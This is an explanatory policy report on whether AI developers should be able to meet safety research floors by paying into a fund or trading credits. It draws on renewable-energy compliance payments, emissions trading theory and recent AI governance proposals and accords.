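# Pay-or-play and tradable credits for meeting AI safety research obligations

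## What does it mean to pay or trade instead of doing the research?

A safety research obligation requires companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to devote at least a minimum amount of computing power, money or staff to making AI systems safe. Lawmakers can require every company to do its own research, or they can allow substitutes. Under pay-or-play, a company may do the required research or pay a set sum into a fund that finances research elsewhere. Under a credit system, it may buy certificates from another company that did more research than required. Electricity regulators in some American states have for years allowed suppliers to use both substitutes to meet requirements to sell a minimum amount of renewable power.

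### Why developers may do too little safety research

A developer of large AI models has to divide its chips among several uses, which Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts into serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research aims to make AI systems more able, for example by training a stronger model. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and other work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Using chips for safety research means giving up revenue from customers or progress on the next model, even when the developer already owns the hardware.

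How much safety research developers do is uncertain. Gan's reference scenario gives 50 percent of computing power (compute) to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company's compute report with 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for all other research and 19 percent for serving customers. Both sets of figures are illustrative. Gan also cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, which attribute at least 73 percent of compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers but don't break those uses down.

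The usual argument for making developers do more is that knowledge of how to make an AI system safe is close to a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, defines a public good as something available to all, which one party can use without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. The developer that produces safety knowledge pays the whole cost, while rivals can copy the method and the public benefits from the lower risk for free. Each developer then has a reason to wait for somebody else's research, which economists call free-riding. *Position* (2025), a paper in favor of releasing small versions of large models, recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private firms invest less in inventions than society would prefer because others can copy the ideas.

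Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of three developers can carry out one safety project for $10 million, and that every project is worth $6 million to each developer and $30 million to the public. Each project would produce $48 million of benefit, but no developer would start one for its own return of $6 million. If all three did their projects, each would spend $10 million and receive $18 million of benefit, a net gain of $8 million. But a developer that skipped its own project would gain $12 million from the other two and spend nothing, so each has a financial reason to break a voluntary promise. A rule that binds all three would leave each of them better off than if none of them did the research. This calculation assumes that rivals can use each other's results. Where they can't, the rule has to be justified by the benefit to the public.

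Competition makes matters worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers racing for commercial leadership when a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all of them stand to gain. With three developers, each takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and each fears losing the prize if it slows down. Less formally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that companies may lack a reason to invest in research that reduces harm to third parties, and that those that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals.

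Developers may do some safety research even without an obligation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that companies have put a great deal of work into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and that remains central to their products. Trout expects the shortage to be in exploratory work, such as new designs with provable safety properties, where a developer pays up front and everyone can use the results. The evidence for a shortage is fairly indirect. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, but the survey measures opinion, not spending.

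Theoretical results are also mixed for everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not capture the full benefit of its spending. A legal minimum raises investment in this model, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy does not address catastrophic risks, for which the public-good argument is strongest.

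### The safety floor and its units

A safety floor is the minimum amount of safety research that each covered developer, meaning each company the rule applies to, must do. Six AI and chip companies signed a different kind of commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. By Gan's account, it commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside auditors and board oversight, and it carries no penalties. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31. A floor would also need auditors, but they would check how much safety research each developer does.

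That quantity needs a unit, and recent proposals favor a share of compute. One example is the 25 percent minimum in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes a way to count compute by use: companies regularly report what they use it for, and outside auditors verify the reports. Classifying those uses is the hard part. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of capability work for this kind of rule but concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect one.

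The wording of a compute floor matters as much as the percentage. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to then to align AI systems far more capable than people. Because that amount is fixed, it becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grows. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, and at that rate 20 percent of today's stock is 1.25 percent of the stock two years from now. A floor defined as a share of current compute grows with the company.

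The second possible measure is money. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget share covers salaries, chips and outside grants in one figure, but a company can meet it by paying more for the same work. Lawmakers could also count staff time, which is a closer measure of the attention skilled people give a problem. But that would leave out the compute those people use and any research that AI models carry out themselves.

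A floor on safety research, whatever its unit, does not limit how fast developers build AI. In Gan's race model, raising the share of compute that every developer spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because developers offset part of the extra safety by racing faster. With the same safety share and a common limit on pace, the probability is 4.1 percent. These percentages come from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but they are a reason to combine a floor with other rules.

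### One missing unit, three ways to supply it

Rhode Island's electricity rules are a working example. Companies that sell electricity to customers in the state must get a rising percentage of it from renewable sources, 41 percent in 2026. They prove this to the Rhode Island Public Utilities Commission with certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour. A supplier that is short of certificates may instead pay $50 per missing megawatt-hour, in 2003 prices, into the state's Renewable Energy Development Fund. This is an alternative compliance payment (ACP), which discharges an obligation at a fixed price per missing unit. The rate rose with inflation from $57.12 in 2007 to $67.00 in 2016, according to the commission's *Alternative Compliance Payment Rate* (2026).

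Suppose a safety floor requires each covered developer to do ten units of research a year, where a unit is a fixed block of compute that an auditor has checked. Developer A has done nine. A tenth unit would cost it $3 million, because its safety team is small and it would have to take chips away from paying customers. Developer B has done its ten and could do an eleventh for $1.5 million. The alternative compliance payment (ACP) is $2.5 million.

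A can do the research. It spends $3 million, and both developers finish the year with ten units.

A can also buy a safety credit, a certificate for one unit of safety research that its holder may sell or use to meet a floor. B does an eleventh unit, receives a credit for it and sells the credit to A for, say, $2 million. A gives it to the regulator, who cancels it so that nobody can use it again. The two developers have still done twenty units in total, nine by A and eleven by B, but the last one cost $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Rhode Island similarly guards against double use by barring a supplier from counting the same certificate toward another state's target. It also lets suppliers save surplus certificates for up to two years, up to a limit of 30 percent of a year's obligation. Under a similar rule, A could cover its gap with a spare unit from last year.

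A can instead pay $2.5 million to the shared fund, which spends the payments on safety research. The payment ends A's obligation, even though the research has not yet been done. If the fund finds a university group that can do an equivalent unit for $2 million, the payment buys 1.25 units. If the best available group needs $5 million, the payment buys half a unit, and it buys no research if the fund leaves the money unspent.

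A will never pay B more than $2.5 million for a credit, since it could pay the fund instead. For this reason, the Climate Policy Initiative's *Limiting the Cost of Renewables* (2012) describes the ACP as effectively a price ceiling on certificates. With these numbers, A will not do the tenth unit itself either, because buying a credit and paying the fund are both cheaper.

### How the payment differs from a fine, a tax and a subsidy

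A developer that pays $2.5 million for falling short has not committed a breach, so the payment is not a fine. The Rhode Island Public Utilities Commission makes the same distinction for electricity suppliers and imposes no sanction on one that complies by paying. If a supplier fails to comply, the commission first sends a warning letter, then suspends its license and stops it from enrolling new customers, and finally revokes the license. A sanctioned supplier must still make good its shortfall. The distinction also affects household bills, because the utilities that distribute electricity may recover prudent compliance payments through their rates but must bear financial penalties themselves.

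A company owes a tax on an activity whether or not it has met a floor. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, should fund safety research. Under such a tax, B would pay for every chip despite its good record, and paying would not bring A any closer to ten units. Under the ACP, A owes only for the unit it lacks, and B owes nothing.

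A subsidy pays the researcher, and a developer that does not want the money can ignore it. Trout lists tax incentives among the market-based proposals for AI and considers public grants essential for exploratory safety research. Taxpayers bear the cost of both. A safety credit also pays B for work beyond its duty, but the money comes from A.

### Two expectations about the missing unit

Letting companies pay or trade may send the research to whoever does it best. B may have better researchers than A, or the fund may find better ones outside both companies. This is an advantage if the total amount of good safety research matters more than who does it. But the same flexibility may let the companies that most need to do the research avoid it. A may be a unit short because it has neglected safety, and what B learns about its own models may not protect the people who depend on A's.

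Which expectation fits a given scheme depends partly on the price. *OAR 860-083-0500*, an Oregon electricity rule, requires the state's regulator to set the payment so that companies still have an adequate incentive to buy or generate renewable power instead of paying. It also depends on the unit, since a trade is fair only if B's eleventh unit amounts to as much research as A's tenth. A third factor is additionality, meaning whether B did the eleventh unit because of the credit or would have done it anyway. How much A's users lose when the work moves to B depends on transfer, the degree to which research on B's models makes A's models safer. Paying may also leave A less able to do the research, if it stops building a team that could do ten units because it can always buy the ones it lacks.

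## Who has proposed this for AI developers?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed the closest thing to pay-or-play in AI policy. Its proposal would require each developer to use a minimum share of its compute, for example 25 percent, for safety research that it publishes, or to donate that compute to outside nonprofits. Other authors have proposed markets, taxes or tax credits with no minimum for safety research, or a minimum with no alternative way to meet it. None of these proposals includes a safety credit that one developer could sell to another. California's law on advanced AI, the European Union's AI Act and the White House accord don't set a minimum for safety research.

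### A floor that developers can meet by donating compute

According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a July 2026 open letter to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", or deliberately slowing, automated AI development. The AI Futures Project spent most of a week turning that request into possible domestic rules, which it calls tentative. One option would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

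Suppose a company has one million chips and must devote 250,000 of them to safety research. If its own safety teams can use only 150,000, it can let nonprofits use the other 100,000. The company then avoids hiring a larger safety team, but it gives up as many chips as if it had done all the research itself.

If a regulator fixed an alternative compliance payment in dollars and the value of chip time then doubled, a developer could keep chips worth twice as much for the same payment. A developer that donates compute instead gives up more whenever its chips become more valuable, so the donation option has no price ceiling. The developer has little to gain from donating except saving the salaries and management time that a larger team would require.

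The AI Futures Project doesn't develop the option beyond that one sentence. It leaves open which nonprofits would qualify, whether a developer could donate to a nonprofit it controls, and whether recipients would also have to publish their work. It does not propose a cash payment, a shared fund or a market in surplus research. In a footnote, it credits Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has worked at Anthropic, with inspiring the proposal, but it doesn't say whether the donation option was part of his idea.

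The AI Futures Project suggests starting the floor at about 5 percent and eventually raising it to 25 percent. The starting level is low enough that little harm would follow even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the rules, including the publication requirement meant to discourage such spending, until the floor produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and would then raise the percentage. The group also wants the government and companies to begin a pilot of roughly 5 to 20 percent now. It is confident that strong restrictions make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, and its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose such restrictions sooner.

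At least one developer may already be close to the starting figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's 6 percent estimate for the week of July 13 to 20. That figure excludes chips that serve customers, while the proposed floor counts all compute. In the illustrative company report by Larsen and Dean, research of all kinds takes 68 percent of compute. If the same were true of Anthropic, its safety work would have used about 4 percent of the total. A 5 percent floor would then require slightly more than Anthropic did that week, and a 25 percent floor about six times as much. This is a rough comparison based on a single week. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down.

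Starting with a low requirement may waste time. Gan models a developer that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. In the model, safety knowledge gained early makes what the developer builds later less dangerous. In one scenario, a rule that takes the extra safety compute from customers and concentrates it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. But Gan assumes that the regulator can recognize safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests 5 percent because regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. The distinction also affects Gan's results. Committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside in the model, unless the safety work also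 advances capability.

### A market in permission to train

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in February 2026, Christoph proposes a market modeled on the European Union's carbon trading system. In that system, regulators cap total emissions and distribute permits, and companies that cut emissions cheaply can sell the permits they don't need. Christoph would apply the same method to the compute that developers use to train their most powerful models.

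A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, based on compute and signs of what the model can do. It would then cap the total compute available for such runs in a given period and issue permits denominated in units of compute, at least some of them by auction. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk that people will misuse its models. Their findings would feed into a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs per unit of compute. Developers could trade permits. Random audits and escalating penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying.

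Say two developers, C and D, each plan a training run of 100 units. C has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits. D's multiplier is 1.5, so it needs 150. At $1 million per permit, D pays $70 million more than C because its safeguards are weaker. If D could lower its multiplier to 1.0 by spending $30 million on better safeguards, it would save $50 million on permits, for a net saving of $20 million.

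If D makes no improvement, holds only 130 permits and buys 20 spare ones from C, the extra permits let it use about 13 more units of compute for training. D has not bought any safety research, and C has not done any extra research in order to sell. The trade moves permission to train from one company to another, whereas a safety credit would certify that somebody had done a unit of research.

The market could still lead to more safety research, because developers would want lower multipliers. But it would reward only what improves a developer's own evaluation. D could earn a lower multiplier by hiring a contractor to install safeguards or by copying methods that C had published, and C would receive nothing for publishing them. The AI Futures Project sees a related weakness in another of its options, a legal limit on the risk each company creates per month. The limit would give companies a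 reason to keep near-term risk low, but perhaps not enough reason to do long-run safety research. Christoph's permits would be a poor replacement for a safety floor, because the shortage that justifies a floor is probably greatest in research whose results everyone can use.

Christoph does include something like a shared fund. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety-related public goods in countries that lack them, but a developer could not reduce its obligations by paying extra into it. Christoph also acknowledges that compute is not itself a harm, and that developers might split training into smaller runs to stay below the threshold.

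One cap-and-trade proposal for AI aims to lower emissions and improve opportunities for academics and small companies, not to improve safety. It would limit the computation that companies use to run their models and let efficient operators profit from using less, whether or not they do any safety research.

A safety credit scheme would need both the AI Futures Project's floor and Christoph's trading. It would also need a standard unit of research, which neither proposal provides because both measure compute instead. Christoph's proposal trades compute, which cloud providers already measure by the hour, and the AI Futures Project's counts the compute used for research.

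### Minimum shares without a substitute

Other advocates ask for a minimum without offering developers an alternative to meeting it. Bengio and colleagues, for example, call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. More recently, ptd (2026) asked companies to commit 25 percent of compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and larger shares after that, in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The ECI combines results from many tests of AI ability into a single score. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the largest AI-enabled attack so far, scored 169.

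The percentage comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs at the low end, by ptd's figures. The midpoint is 25 percent. The threshold seems to come from comparing the Chernobyl accident with the AI-enabled attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The post puts the damage at $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3 billion to $6 billion for the attack. Chernobyl therefore did between 117 and 233 times as much damage, which is about seven or eight doublings. If danger doubles with every five points on the index, as ptd assumes, that difference equals 34 to 39 points. Adding these to 169 gives a range of 203 to 208.

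The numbers are weak support for a legal minimum. A nuclear plant's safety budget pays largely for equipment and procedures, which are more like the safeguards on a finished model than like research. The doubling rule is also a guess, and ptd calls it heavily simplified and inaccurate. The post describes 25 percent as far too little for AI that is about to outperform the best human experts, which one forecasting model predicts will happen at about 210 points. Its main argument is the political one that companies could accept a specific and fairly modest commitment now, and governments could build on that precedent later.

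OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute shows why a safety floor would need to specify which work counts and who checks it. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the pledge as a promise to a new safety team, which the company disbanded less than a year later. OpenAI later wrote that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the whole company and that it was keeping its promise, but it had not agreed to an audit that could settle whether it was doing so.

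Some plans limit capability research instead of requiring safety research. Larsen and Dean propose that companies shift compute away from capability research, and estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capability by about a year. In their example of such a shift, research that does not advance capability rises from 4 to 11 percent of compute and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so most of the freed compute goes to customers. A company subject only to a cap could use all of the freed compute to serve customers and do no additional safety research. Larsen and Dean also count work that improves both safety and capability as capability research, so a cap might discourage some research that a safety floor would reward.

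The Institute for Progress prefers incentives to a fixed share for safety research. Under its proposal, if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and compute out of the riskiest work. Companies could move them into safety research, protecting society against AI-enabled threats, or getting existing AI into wider use. The institute doesn't list a safety floor among its 23 near-term recommendations, which include transparency laws and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models.

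Executives at AI developers have also called for new laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, sets out five principles for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. Gan notes that Amodei has argued for using the time gained by a slower pace for safety research. None of the five principles, as Amodei names them, requires a minimum amount of that research.

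### Taxes and tax credits

A government can also fund safety research without requiring any developer to do it. One way would be a tax on GPUs, which Charles Jones has asked about. If companies bought $200 billion of chips in a year, a 1 percent tax would raise $2 billion. The revenue would rise and fall with chip purchases. The tax would also make safety research slightly more expensive, unless the government exempted chips used for it.

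Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25 percent tax credit for companies that spend more on qualifying research than they did in the previous year. To qualify, a company would have to publish its findings, except for sensitive details, and maintain a published policy on how it manages the risks of its models. The US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would administer the credit. The group recommends that the credit expire after ten years so that lawmakers would review whether it had worked.

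The credit's effect depends on how close developers are to doing the research anyway. Suppose a $10 million project is worth $6 million to the developer and far more to the public. The 25 percent credit lowers the developer's cost to $7.5 million, which is still more than the project is worth to it. The credit would have to exceed 40 percent before the developer had a financial reason to start. A project worth $8 million to the developer would go ahead with the 25 percent credit, but this is the sort of research that already benefits its own products. The credit is therefore weakest for research whose benefits go mainly to other companies and the public.

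The list of qualifying research is also broad, covering data privacy, bias and ways for people to work with AI as well as alignment and protection against attacks. A company could claim the credit for expanding its privacy team without doing more alignment research. A safety floor defined as broadly would have the same problem, and trading would make it worse because developers would have a reason to sell credits for whichever qualifying work cost them least.

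### The legal position in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, release information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't set a minimum for spending on safety research, but the state can seek penalties from a developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a developer committed a minimum share of compute to safety research in its framework, California could probably enforce that commitment, though the law doesn't require developers to make one.

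The EU's AI Act goes further in the safety work it requires. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against intruders. Some of this work is safety research in a broad sense, but the requirements concern developers' own models and set no minimum share of compute, money or staff. A voluntary code of practice under the Act comes somewhat closer, since companies that sign it promise appropriate staff, money and compute for managing these risks, but it doesn't specify amounts.

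Neither law offers pay-or-play. A company that fails to meet its duties under the AI Act can be fined, but it still has to meet them after paying.

The newest commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed in September. The accord calls for internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. These controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without permission.

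The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump described it as morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In December the companies added dates. Stan reports that, besides hiring an outside auditor, each is to form its internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of that month. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

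A company may have to do some safety research to build the controls it has promised. But it could meet all these deadlines while reducing the share of its compute that goes to safety research, because the commitments concern controls and the people who check them. The accord also acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. That would make the audits compulsory, but lawmakers would still have to add a safety floor and any option to pay or trade.

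## When does trading get more research for the same cost?

Trading saves money when an extra unit of safety research costs one developer more than another. Suppose developers A, B and C each owe 100 units a year. Each starts with the work that suits its staff best and uses its least busy chips, so its marginal cost, the cost of doing one more unit, rises as it does more. After q units, the next one costs A $0.01q million, B $0.02q million and C $0.04q million. At 100 units, the marginal cost is $1 million for A, $2 million for B and $4 million for C.

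If each developer does its own 100 units, A spends $50 million, B $100 million and C $200 million, for a total of $350 million. But C would save about $4 million by doing one unit fewer, and A could do that unit for about $1 million, so both gain if C pays A any price in between. The developers can keep trading until the next unit would cost all three the same. At a credit price of p million dollars, A does 100p units, B 50p and C 25p, because each stops where its marginal cost reaches the price. Together they do 175p units, so the price that yields 300 units is about $1.71 million.

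| Developer | Cost of doing 100 units itself | Units done with trade | Cost of those units | Credits | Total bill with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50m | 171 | $147m | sells 71 for $122m | $24m |
| B | $100m | 86 | $73m | buys 14 for $24m | $98m |
| C | $200m | 43 | $37m | buys 57 for $98m | $135m |
| Total | $350m | 300 | $257m | | $257m |

With trading, the same 300 units cost $93 million less. Lawmakers could instead get a sixth more research for the original $350 million by raising each floor to about 117 units. The credit price would then be $2 million, and A, B and C would do 200, 100 and 50 units. But B would pay $133 million instead of $100 million, while A and C would each pay about $17 million less than under the original floors without trade, so B would have a reason to oppose the change.

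*Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) showed that a competitive market in pollution licenses can reach a target at the lowest total cost. As Tietenberg (2003) notes, the market reaches that cost however the regulator divides the licenses at the start. Under a safety floor, lawmakers could therefore require 150 units from A, 100 from B and 50 from C, and the three would still end up doing 171, 86 and 43. The choice of floors would change who pays but not the total cost.

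That independence often fails. Hahn and Stavins, in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, list several possible causes, including market power, the cost of making a trade, and companies that don't try to minimize their costs. They find evidence of independence in some real programs but not all. According to *The Market for Bads* (1987), early emissions trading in the United States cut companies' compliance costs substantially with almost no effect on the environment, but the savings fell far short of their potential, partly because industry and environmental groups fought over who owned the right to pollute. Dolšak (2024), comparing markets in air pollution permits, also concludes that trading does not always succeed.

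The saving also depends on how much costs differ. If the three marginal costs were $0.018q, $0.02q and $0.022q million, trading would save about $2 million out of $300 million, and auditing the credits could easily cost more than that. Developers of the largest models buy similar chips and hire from the same small group of researchers, so their costs may be closer than in the first example. The whole calculation assumes that a unit of research is worth the same whoever does it.

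### A floor counted in dollars

Trading achieves almost nothing if the floor is measured in dollars spent. Suppose each of three developers, A, B and C, must spend $100 million a year on safety research. If A spends an extra dollar so that C can spend a dollar less, the total is still $300 million. C would pay at most a dollar for that credit and A would accept no less, so neither saves anything.

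This is true even though the two companies get different amounts of research for their money. With the cost curves above, $100 million buys 141 units at A and 71 at C. Another million dollars would buy about 0.7 of a unit at A and half as much at C. Moving money from C to A would produce more research, but credits awarded per dollar spent give neither company a reason to move it.

The one exception is when developers recover different shares of their safety spending because the research also improves their products. If A recovered 60 cents of every safety dollar and C recovered 20 cents, the net cost of a dollar would be 40 cents for A and 80 cents for C, so C could pay A 60 cents for each dollar of credit. This exception isn't helpful, because trading would move money toward the research with the largest commercial return, which developers already have the most reason to do.

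A credit is useful only if it counts either research output or an input that costs some developers more than others, as compute can. Suppose developer C has customers waiting and gives up $4 of revenue for every chip-hour it spends on safety research, while developer A has spare capacity and gives up $2. If A provides one million of the chip-hours that C owes, the two save $2 million between them.

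Even this saving disappears if companies can rent chips to each other freely. At a market rent of $3 per chip-hour, A could earn $3 by renting out a spare chip for an hour, and C could replace a busy one for $3, so an hour of safety research would cost both the same. A credit counted in compute therefore saves money mainly where renting is hard, for example because contracts are long or a developer won't run its models on a rival's machines. Such a credit also doesn't guarantee results. If A's researchers learned half as much from each hour as C's, the trade would save $2 million but lose half of the research that C would have done.

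### Fixing the amount or fixing the price

A regulator doesn't know the cost curves in advance. It can require 300 units and accept whatever cost results, or it can fix a price and let developers choose how many units to do. For example, it could charge $1.71 million for every missing unit or pay that much for every unit done. If costs are what the regulator expected, both rules produce 300 units.

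Suppose every unit costs $0.5 million more than expected. With a required amount, developers still do 300 units, and the credit price rises to $2.21 million. With a fixed price of $1.71 million, they stop at about 213 units, because each further unit would cost more than that.

The better outcome depends on what the 87 missing units were worth. If every unit is worth $1.71 million to society however many others there are, developers were right to stop, and requiring all 300 would waste about $22 million. But if research becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, with every missing unit raising the value of the next by $40,000, then at 213 units another unit would be worth $5.2 million and cost only $1.71 million. The fixed price would then leave society about $131 million worse off than requiring 300 units would.

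Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, turned this comparison into a general formula in 1974. It gives the expected advantage of a fixed price over a fixed amount, and in simplified notation it reads

Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, c is how much marginal cost rises with each additional unit, and b is how much the value of another unit rises with each missing one. Setting a price is better if c is larger than b, and setting an amount is better if b is larger. In the example c is about $5,700 per unit, so a price is better in the flat case, where b is zero, and an amount is better in the steep case, where b is $40,000. A larger error about costs doesn't change which rule is better, but it makes the wrong choice more expensive.

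Weitzman illustrates the steep case with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, because some could supply them more cheaply than others. Setting a price per flight would be worse, because too few planes might turn up and people would die. He also notes that a fixed price can be enormously worse than a fixed amount under fairly common conditions, such as a sharp bend in the benefits or nearly constant marginal costs, while a fixed amount is that much worse only under an unusual combination of conditions. A planner who is unsure of the cost and benefit curves and wants above all to avoid a very bad mistake will often fix the amount.

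For AI, the choice depends on how sharply harm rises as safety research falls. If a small shortfall in research could mean the difference between a model that developers can control and one that they can't, b is large and the regulator should fix the amount. In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about benefits affects both rules equally as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, so not knowing the harm is not by itself a reason to fix the amount.

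In safety research, the cost of a useful result and the danger of not having it are probably related. If alignment turns out to be harder than expected, both will be higher. Under a fixed price, developers would then cut back just when the research mattered most. Weitzman shows in a footnote that this kind of correlation favors fixing the amount instead of the price, and in another that uncertainty about how strongly companies will respond to a price does too. No government has experience with how much more safety research a developer would do for an extra million dollars.

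The curve may also be fairly flat. Safety knowledge accumulates, so a poor year may matter little if developers make up for it in the next one. Weitzman also expects benefits to flatten over longer periods because people find substitutes. In the short run, the choice between the rules may hardly matter, because if the number of people who can do the work is limited, marginal cost rises very steeply and either rule produces about the same amount. Fixing the number of units is also less useful if the units are a poor measure of safety.

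A price also directs work to the cheapest producers, which helps most when there are many producers and their costs vary independently. This advantage shrinks when there are few producers and their costs move together, as they would for developers that use the same chips and methods. Tradable credits can also direct work to the cheapest producers, without giving up control of the total amount. In a footnote, Weitzman describes fixing the total and dividing it through a market as an even better procedure when many firms produce an identical output.

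The condition about identical output matters because fixed individual quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are imperfect substitutes, according to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis to credits. If A's research did nothing for the safety of C's models, lawmakers would do better with a separate floor for each developer or with a price.

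The argument supports a required amount, though less firmly than the rescue example might suggest. It depends mainly on difficulty being linked to danger, which seems likely, and on harm rising steeply, which nobody has measured.

### Credits combined with a payment

A regulator can combine the two. Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed doing so for pollution in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. Companies trade a fixed number of licenses, pay a charge on any emissions that their licenses don't cover, and receive a smaller subsidy for licenses they leave unused.

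For safety research, the charge corresponds to the alternative compliance payment. Suppose the regulator expects credits to cost about $2 million, sets the payment at $5 million and promises to buy surplus credits at $1 million. If the last required units cost $3 million each, developers do all of them. If those units would cost $8 million each, developers make the $5 million payment for each one instead, and less research gets done than required. If units beyond the requirement cost only $0.5 million each, developers do extra and sell the surplus credits to the government. The amount of research stays fixed over the range of costs the regulator considers plausible and adjusts outside it.

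The scheme can do better than a price alone or a required amount alone, provided the payment reflects the harm from a missing unit. When harm rises steeply, a single payment cannot match it for every shortfall. In the steep example, the next unit was worth $1.71 million when developers had done 300 units and $5.2 million when they had done 213. A flat payment of $2 million per unit would be about right for the first few missing units and far too low for the rest.

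The regulator could make the payment rise with the shortfall, say from $2 million for a developer's first five missing units to $6 million after that. But companies that face different payments will stop at different marginal costs, which undoes part of the gain from trading. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) studies this trade-off for pollution. In its model, the best schedule is steeper when the regulator is less certain about the general level of costs, and flatter when the regulator can see that companies differ from one another. A regulator of AI developers would initially know very little about the cost of a unit, which favors a steep schedule.

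When harm rises steeply as research falls short, but nobody knows how steeply, lawmakers should therefore set the payment well above the expected credit price. Too high a payment wastes some money if research proves expensive, but too low a payment loses the research, and nobody may notice how much that mattered until a model causes harm. If lawmakers believe that preventing disaster requires some minimum amount of research, they should not accept payment in place of any of that minimum.

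### A market with five traders

The cost savings above all assume that no company can move the credit price by itself. The White House accord has only five AI developers among its signatories, and a safety floor might cover few others. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) examines a permit market in which one company is large enough to influence the price. If that company is a seller, it offers too few permits in order to keep the price up, and if it is a buyer, it buys too few in order to keep the price down. Total costs then exceed the minimum unless the regulator happens to give the company exactly as many permits as it would want to end up with.

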